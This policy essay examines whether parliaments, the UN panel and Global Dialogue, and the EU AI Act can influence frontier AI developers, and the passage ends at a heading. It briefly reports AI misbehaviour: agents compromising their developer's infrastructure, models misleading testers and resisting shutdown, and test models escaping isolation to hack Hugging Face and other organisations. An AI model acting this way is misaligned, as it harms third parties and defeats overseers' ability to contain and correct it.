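# Whether Parliaments, the United Nations, Unions and Civil Society Can Shape AI Development

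## What shaping AI development means and why the power to do it is doubted

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The few companies that train them, nearly all American or Chinese, are called frontier developers. Their managers largely decide the direction of development, meaning what AI is built, how fast, for what uses and under what checks. Parliaments, the United Nations, trade unions and campaign groups try to change those decisions. Many observers doubt that they can, at a time when trust in public institutions is low in many countries and populist movements are strong.

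### Who builds frontier AI, and how fast

*Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". The table below lists the main ones. Its last column estimates the computing capacity that each American developer used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are rough. The true figure for Google DeepMind, for example, could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million.

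| Developer | Country | A recent model | Computing capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 4 | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | Muse Wonder | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (also called xAI) | United States | Grok 4.7 | 0.62 million |
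| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | no estimate |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4 Max | no estimate |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | no estimate |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 | no estimate |
| Xiaomi | China | Mimo V2.6 Flash | no estimate |

Companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, and universities and governments produced few, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. The chapter reports 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China.

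The Chinese developers are behind, by a margin that depends on the measure. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The leading model scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. A month later the leader scored 65 and Kimi 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which estimated that the lag was three to six months and could grow to nine. On the website Arena, where users vote blind between models' answers, the best Chinese model ranked only 22nd overall in late November. But IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on that week's votes, also shows Alibaba in ninth place for building web pages. The commercial gap is much wider. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic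 together earn from AI.

Two examples give an idea of the pace. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026). The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second example is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, and in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

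The developers have begun to discuss among themselves whether to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits, based partly on loss, that no company would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Under this proposal the companies would set the limits and judge for themselves whether they had met the conditions, but Pachocki also wants mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

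### Where an outside body can act

An outside body has leverage over an AI developer when it can grant or withhold something the developer needs, or make it harder or more expensive to get. Sources of leverage range from the hardware to the people who use the AI.

- *Chips.* The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result, Tom's Hardware noted.
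- *Energy and land.* A county council can refuse a building permit for a data centre.
- *Training.* A legislature can require developers to check a model for dangerous skills while they are still training it.
- *Release.* A regulator can insist on outside tests before the public gets access to a model.
- *Market access.* The European Union can attach conditions to the sale of models in its 27 member countries, as it does in its AI Act.
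- *Use.* A state can reserve certain acts for people. An AI model may help with a diagnosis, but only a licensed physician may prescribe, as Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, observes.
- *Liability.* A court can make a developer pay for harm or for breaking the law. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for training models on its articles.
- *Public purchasing.* A ministry can refuse to buy any model that no outside auditor has examined.
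- *Staff.* A government can admit foreign researchers or turn them away, and employees can refuse to work on a project.

These openings differ in how far they reach and how many bodies have them. Almost every parliament can regulate how AI is used on its own territory, but this changes little elsewhere. Control over chips affects what a company can build at all, but very few governments have it. Purchasing gives governments less influence than it appears to, because private investment is much larger. The United States government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), while private American investment was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

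### Four degrees of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from getting a meeting to getting a product cancelled, so it helps to divide it into degrees. In a hypothetical case, a parliament debates a bill that would bar developers from starting to train a more capable model until an outside auditor has confirmed that they can monitor their present one. The bill could end in four ways, each representing a different degree of influence.

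1. *Being heard.* Company executives answer a committee's questions, and the parliament drops the bill.
2. *Obtaining information.* The parliament passes only a clause that makes developers publish the results of their monitoring tests. Outsiders learn something new, and training goes on as before.
3. *Changing how models are tested, released or used.* The parliament moves the auditor's check from the start of training to the day of release. A developer trains its next model on its own schedule, then keeps it from customers for three months until the auditor is satisfied.
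4. *Changing what is built or how fast.* The bill passes as drafted, and a developer postpones a training run.

The test in each case is what developers do and why, regardless of the law's wording. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause changed the pace of development, but it isn't evidence of outside influence because no parliament or union caused it.

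Later events at OpenAI show how hard the fourth degree is to establish. On August 7 the company restricted work on a model called Astra, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved much of the freed capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A law that stopped work on one model could have the same result, and anyone who watched only that model would overestimate the law's effect.

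### Trust and populism

Institutional trust is the share of people who say in surveys that they trust a body such as a government or a parliament. It measures people's attitudes, so even a competent body can score badly. Lovén writes about legitimacy instead, which is the social authority that makes people treat a judgment as binding. Lovén compares it to a shared stock that bad decisions use up and sound ones refill.

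Distrust of government and distrust of companies can lead to opposite views on regulation, and people are surveyed about them separately. A voter who distrusts OpenAI may want the government to license AI models, while one who distrusts the government may not. Many people distrust both, and their support for oversight depends largely on who would do it. They might reject a ministry but accept a court or a panel of ordinary citizens.

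Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people. The definition doesn't specify who belongs to the elite, so a populist who has civil servants and scientists in mind will campaign against an AI regulator, while one who has technology billionaires in mind may campaign against a data centre.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics make three separate arguments, and each needs its own answer.

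One argument is that a rule works only if people accept the body that made it and that body understands what it regulates, and that weakened institutions now fall short on both counts. On acceptance, Lovén warns in an opinion essay without measurements that an institution can lose its legitimacy while its daily business continues, until the community it was meant to serve stops taking notice. On understanding, Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses who spoke about AI before the US Congress in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Industry's share of them grew from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group, while academics' share fell to 15%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their largest models, such as the size of the training data, so legislators depend more on what the companies choose to tell them. However, the witness counts don't show whom legislators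 believed, and a parliament can hire its own engineers if it is willing to pay them.

According to the argument from populism, good rules for AI take years of steady technical work, because someone has to develop tests, train inspectors and revise standards as models change. Populist leaders gain votes by attacking experts and undoing what their predecessors did, so this work rarely lasts long enough to matter. The speed of AI makes the problem worse. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep pace with technologies that advance faster than the law. If Congress created a regulator in December 2026 and gave it 18 months to write its first rules, those rules would arrive in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

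A recent American agreement partly supports this argument and partly counts against it. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump, whom political scientists commonly class as a populist, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page document creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This is far from patient, expert rule-making. But the executives promised internal controls during training and deployment, outside auditors, and oversight by a committee of each company's board. If the companies keep these promises, and would not have taken the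 same steps anyway, a populist president will have achieved the third degree of influence without a regulator.

The third argument is about leverage, and it would hold even if every voter trusted parliament. Sceptics reason that companies change course when someone controls a thing they need, and that most parliaments control nothing of the kind. Frontier developers need chips, data centres, electricity, money and skilled people, and these are concentrated in a few places. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The UN has no chips to withhold and no market to close, and a parliament in Nairobi or Lisbon acting alone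 has little more. The American and Chinese governments do have leverage, but it is uncertain whether they will use it.

The opposing premise is that developers depend on public permission, markets and infrastructure that other people control. OpenAI has written that artificial general intelligence, its term for the very capable AI it hopes to build, "must be democratically governed", and that the law should require it and its rivals to track publicly how far AI is automating AI research. A company can easily make such statements and later withdraw them, so its material needs are better evidence of dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so rules for cloud companies can affect them too. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's computing capacity was 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes, and every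 new site needs land and a grid connection.

OpenAI also has to pay for all this. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times the previous year's budget. It serves around a billion users, most of whom must live under governments other than that of the United States, which has some 340 million inhabitants. No single mid-sized country accounts for many of these users, so OpenAI could leave such a market at little cost. Leaving the European Union would be much harder, as would abandoning an American county where construction of a data centre has begun.

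## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has little leverage of its own, so it has tried to influence AI through a scientific panel that provides evidence for all governments to use and a Global Dialogue that they can all attend. Member states promised both in September 2024, in a declaration called the Global Digital Compact, and settled the details on August 26, 2025, in General Assembly resolution 79/325.

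### What the resolution created

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in one report a year, and write shorter briefs when they see a need. Their reports have to be useful to policymakers without prescribing policy. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, and its two Co-Chairs then write a summary.

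Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can make binding rules, inspect developers or impose sanctions. The panel cannot require companies to hand over data, and UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Military AI is outside the remit of both.

To fill the panel, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had to hold an open call with published criteria and propose 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees could not serve, and candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest. Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to Inquirer Plus. The final list included two Americans and two Chinese. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize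 winner, as co-chairs.

### The American objection

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Within a month, the United States publicly opposed the project in the Security Council, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch on September 25, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. When the list of members came to the Assembly on February 12, 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

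The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' official account of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Inquirer Plus reported that the Americans also refused to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Eight days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

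"Regulate" is the wrong word for a panel that isn't even allowed to recommend policy. The worry about authoritarian influence is better founded, and Ukraine had a similar one. Its delegate supported the panel but abstained because, he said, the Russian member had close links to Russian state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

Uruguay replied on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Its delegate regretted the vote and asked for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in shaping the rules for AI. Spain's delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, answered the argument from sovereignty more directly, saying that AI makes countries depend on one another, so no state can build the necessary rules alone. Britain also supported the panel, but said its legitimacy depended on its independence and asked the members to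 publish their working procedures.

### What the panel reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. The report's main warning is about an "evidence dilemma" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but the evidence lags behind the technology and may come too late for them to act. The report soon became an example of this problem. It predicted that AI agents would "soon" complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. Two months later, OpenAI announced its research intern, which already handles some research tasks of a few days.

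Part of the lag exists because developers hold the evidence. They design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Developers also decide how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it, and no outsider verifies these thresholds. The panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

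Testing is also harder because some models can detect that they are being tested, and some mislead their testers. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

The panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. It also listed several steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market, including ASML in machines for making advanced chips and Nvidia in chip design. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to follow AI development. The panel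 therefore defines the AI divide partly as a gap in the ability to influence that development. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud computing may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its safeguards.

The report describes benefits as well as harms. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and has saved thousands from blindness because clinics were already in place to treat them. The panel also links chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to several deaths, and cites an estimate that people have turned pictures of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes.

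The report does not show which rules work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, mostly at the company level, and found little evidence about their effect in practice. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. The report comes close to a recommendation when it calls structured talks between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and a UN platform "one promising option" for hosting them. That finding favours the UN, to which the panel belongs.

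Within a week of the report's publication, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in *Tech Policy Press* that it did not establish the panel's independence. The members serve in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions from governments. But a senior UN official coordinates their secretariat, and funding came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The drafting staff report to the panel on matters of substance, which limits the UN's control over the text.

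### Two days in Geneva

The co-chairs of the panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The Co-Chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

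Guterres used his opening speech, which a machine transcript preserves in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, to make demands of the developers. He asked for common safety baselines for frontier models. He also proposed a child safety pledge with three rules:

- No company should offer children an AI system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight.
- No company should let its AI generate sexual images of children.
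- A system that detects signs of distress in a child must stop and connect the child to a person who can help.

Two weeks earlier he had called on every major AI company to publish the carbon, water and land use of its systems and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. He told the meeting that a few companies had taken first steps, but he had no means of compelling the rest.

The Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A developer could agree with all four without changing anything it does. The first is that AI holds great promise for development, provided countries build their own capacity and weigh the risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and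 children above all, need protection at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The Co-Chairs gathered more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to make capacity-building their top priority, while most other groups chose safety, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

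Governments also disagreed with each other. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the national statements and found explicit references to human rights law from the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but no mention of human rights from Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China. Uruguay's delegation invoked human rights in its own statement but left them out when it delivered the G77's speech, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).

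The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, urged countries to adopt AI widely. She argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do and should help shape standards, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on closing the divide between countries, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Later in July, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai backed both UN bodies, although China is also founding its own AI organisation. China gives up little by supporting the UN bodies publicly, since neither can place demands on Chinese developers. *The Internet Had a North Star*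 (Komaitis, 2026), written by an observer in Geneva, found both powers reluctant to make collective commitments.

Civil society groups sent in more written submissions than any other kind of participant, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Komaitis complains that governments in Geneva kept the decisions to themselves and treated everyone else as guests. He adds that monopolies, job losses and mass surveillance received too little attention. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told him that some major frontier developers had stayed away. Afterwards, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, the groups asked for meaningful participation and a stronger role for the UN's human rights office. They may deserve both, but a larger role in a meeting that decides nothing would give them little influence over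 developers.

### What the New York session must deliver

At the second Dialogue, on May 3 and 4, 2027, the Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, have the harder task of getting governments to agree on what the resolution calls "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the agreed text then goes to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only this one further meeting.

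A common understanding on priorities would identify problems for governments to work on together, but it would not set rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed going further, with six results for the first two sessions, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The Geneva session ended with an 18-page summary, which leaves those results to the New York session. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

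### How far the climate comparison holds

The obvious model for the panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also summarises research without prescribing policy. The UN's environment and weather agencies founded it in 1988. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a common account of the problem just before they began negotiating the UN climate convention, which they adopted in 1992. Later reports informed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the science afterwards.

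The IPCC did not bring emissions down. The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than it did in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, and any country can leave, as the United States has done twice.

The AI panel produced its preliminary report in about three months, whereas the IPCC takes five to seven years over a full cycle of reports. The AI panel is faster partly because governments don't approve its text, but this also makes the text easier for them to disregard. A more serious difference is access to the facts. Scientists in any country can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but people outside OpenAI can see how its unreleased models behave only if the company gives them access.

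AI should be easier to govern than carbon emissions in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models, while nearly everyone on Earth contributes to emissions. Damage to the ozone layer may be a closer precedent. A small number of chemical companies made most of the harmful gases, scientific assessments guided the cuts, and production of the main gases fell almost to zero. But the treaty behind those cuts, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, also gave governments leverage by setting binding limits and restricting trade with countries that did not join, and the AI panel has no such treaty behind it.

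### Is a forum without enforcement worth having?

Supporters of the Dialogue think it can shape AI development because no other forum brings all countries together on formally equal terms. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, argues that the UN's advantage is its combination of universality and legitimacy. There are also practical benefits. A ministry with no AI specialists gets an assessment from the panel that it could not have produced, and in Geneva it meets other governments with the same problem. If a hundred of these governments adopted similar rules, a developer would find it costly to ignore them all. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Another participant thought the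 UN could coordinate existing bodies.

The objection is that a text acceptable to 193 governments will contain only what the least willing can accept. The NYU Center on International Cooperation concedes that this is the forum's greatest challenge. The least willing government in this case also hosts most frontier developers. AI capabilities remain concentrated in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Neither country has to give up anything to attend. Komaitis adds that if the UN avoids the contentious questions, national governments and companies will settle them with less public scrutiny.

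Smaller, more selective gatherings have obtained more from developers. Governments have held four major AI summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such plans, so the summit mostly spread an existing practice, but it did get companies to commit publicly.

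The objection is stronger for now. The UN can change what developers do only if a government with leverage adopts its work, for example if the EU required tests from a UN framework as a condition of sale. That framework doesn't exist yet. An article in EJIL: Talk! argues that the Dialogue's best prospect of real commitments is wider access to AI technology. This would help poorer countries use AI, but developers would still decide how to build it.

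### Withdrawals and unpaid dues

The American retreat from UN bodies directly affects the Dialogue. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, helps run the Dialogue's secretariat, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. The United States is still a member of the UN itself, so it can oppose a text there and ignore it if it passes.

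Money is the other constraint. In its resolution, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and invited governments, companies and foundations to give more. Those resources are shrinking. Member states owed the UN a record $1.57 billion in dues at the end of 2025, with the United States owing the most. The General Assembly then cut the regular budget for 2026 to about $3.45 billion, roughly 7% of what OpenAI plans to spend on computing that year. A panel that reviews existing research can manage on little, but a UN laboratory that tested frontier models would need specialists and computing power that the organisation cannot afford. Guterres's planned Global Fund for AI, meant to bring skills, data and computing power to poorer countries, would depend on new donors.

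### Influence so far

The UN has reached the first degree of influence, being heard. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke at the Dialogue. Executives from Anthropic and Google joined heads of state on a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched that month. The panel has not reached the second degree, because it compiled published research and obtained no new information from developers. No developer appears to have changed a test, a release or a training run because of the panel or the Dialogue.

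After the Global Digital Compact, the UN took 21 months to set up its panel and hold its first meeting in Geneva. According to a study that the panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it doubled between three and five times over those 21 months. The first text on which governments must agree is due for the review in September 2027, three years after the compact.

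## The European Union's AI Act and its first demands on developers

Unlike the UN, the European Union has a market of roughly 450 million people in which developers want to sell. Some rules in its 2024 AI Act apply to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

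### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission's original proposal of April 21, 2021 contained no rules for such models. It sorted AI by use, banning a few practices and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A model that can screen applicants, write poems and fix code fitted none of the categories. This mattered little until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

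On June 14, 2023, the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for amendments that would require developers of "foundation models" to assess and reduce risks and to disclose copyrighted training material. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace these requirements with codes of conduct, partly to protect the young European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In the compromise of December 2023, Parliament kept binding rules but accepted that the heaviest would apply only to the most capable models.

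| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2023 | Parliament adds duties for general-purpose models | 25 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | 63 |
| August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply | 75 |

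The fairest measure of the EU's speed is the time from Parliament's amendments to enforcement, almost 38 months. GPT-4 was three months old when Parliament voted, and OpenAI was already testing a successor to GPT-5.6 when enforcement began.

### What a developer must do

A company that wants to offer one of the most advanced models in the EU must do six things. The first two are required of all developers of general-purpose models, and the other four only of those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

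1. *Classify the model.* Under thresholds that the European Commission publishes, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Above 10²⁵, a hundred times as many, the law presumes systemic risk and the developer must notify the Commission. The Commission is reviewing the upper threshold.
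2. *Document it.* The developer keeps technical documentation, informs companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training data.
3. *Test it.* The tests must include adversarial ones, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
4. *Assess and reduce the risks.* These include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.
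5. *Protect it.* Thieves must not be able to copy the model, whether over a network or by entering a data centre.
6. *Report serious incidents.* The developer must tell the Commission without undue delay and explain what it is doing about them.

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are excused from some of the paperwork. This exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The Act does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Unlike a drug company, which needs approval before it sells a new medicine in Europe, an AI developer can release a model when it chooses and answer questions later.

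### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models wherever the developer is based. It usually begins by requesting information. A company that ignores the first request can expect a second, and then a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can demand access to the model and conduct its own evaluation. It can then order corrections, and in serious cases the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market.

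The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so it applies to all the large developers. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. At that turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which OpenAI spends on computing in about eleven days. But the Commission must calculate the maximum from turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed roughly $390 million.

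Losing the European market would cost a developer far more than that, but the Commission would need strong evidence to justify such a step in court, and it has few people to gather that evidence. McNeil (2026) reported that the Commission presented an enforcement team of 38 on July 31, 2026. Earlier in the year, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office but doesn't do its daily work.

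### The code of practice

The Act describes most duties in a sentence or two, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the details. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign get a simpler way to show that they obey the law, and those that don't must explain to the Commission how else they will comply.

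OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which the Commission allows. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

The code's effect on what signatories did is harder to establish. OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its safety practices match the code, but based it on its 2023 Preparedness Framework. Like the company promises made at the Seoul summit, the code largely put existing practice into a common form. It did add a promise to report to an outside body, the AI Office, on the risks of each advanced model that signatories release.

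Developers cooperated unevenly in the year before enforcement began. In March 2026 an official complained that some smaller companies had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026). The law had required a summary of training data for new models since August 2025, but nobody could fine developers over it for the first twelve months. Euractiv found that many developers published only a sketchy summary or none at all.

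### The incidents of July 2026

In mid-July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and put the models in what it called a highly isolated environment. The models gained access to the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was. On July 21 OpenAI said the agent was its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests.

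Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who steered the AI Act through Parliament as co-rapporteur, complained that the EU had learnt of the OpenAI case from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. But Commission officials told reporters on July 31 that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, the reporting duty worked in these two cases even though the Commission could not yet punish anyone for neglecting it. Parliament and the public still had to wait for the companies' announcements.

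Later cases strengthened Benifei's complaint. Four security researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between May 11 and July 2. The agents made 14,666 edits, and some tried to exploit the site's security flaws. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, although it was in contact with the AI Office. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it.

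It is also uncertain whether the Act covers such events. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes a dispute over how this applies to a test that was meant to stay in a laboratory and became a real-world one only because the model escaped. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Victims have a separate problem, because the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive. Benifei told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the withdrawal left gaps in the law.

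### The first requests for information

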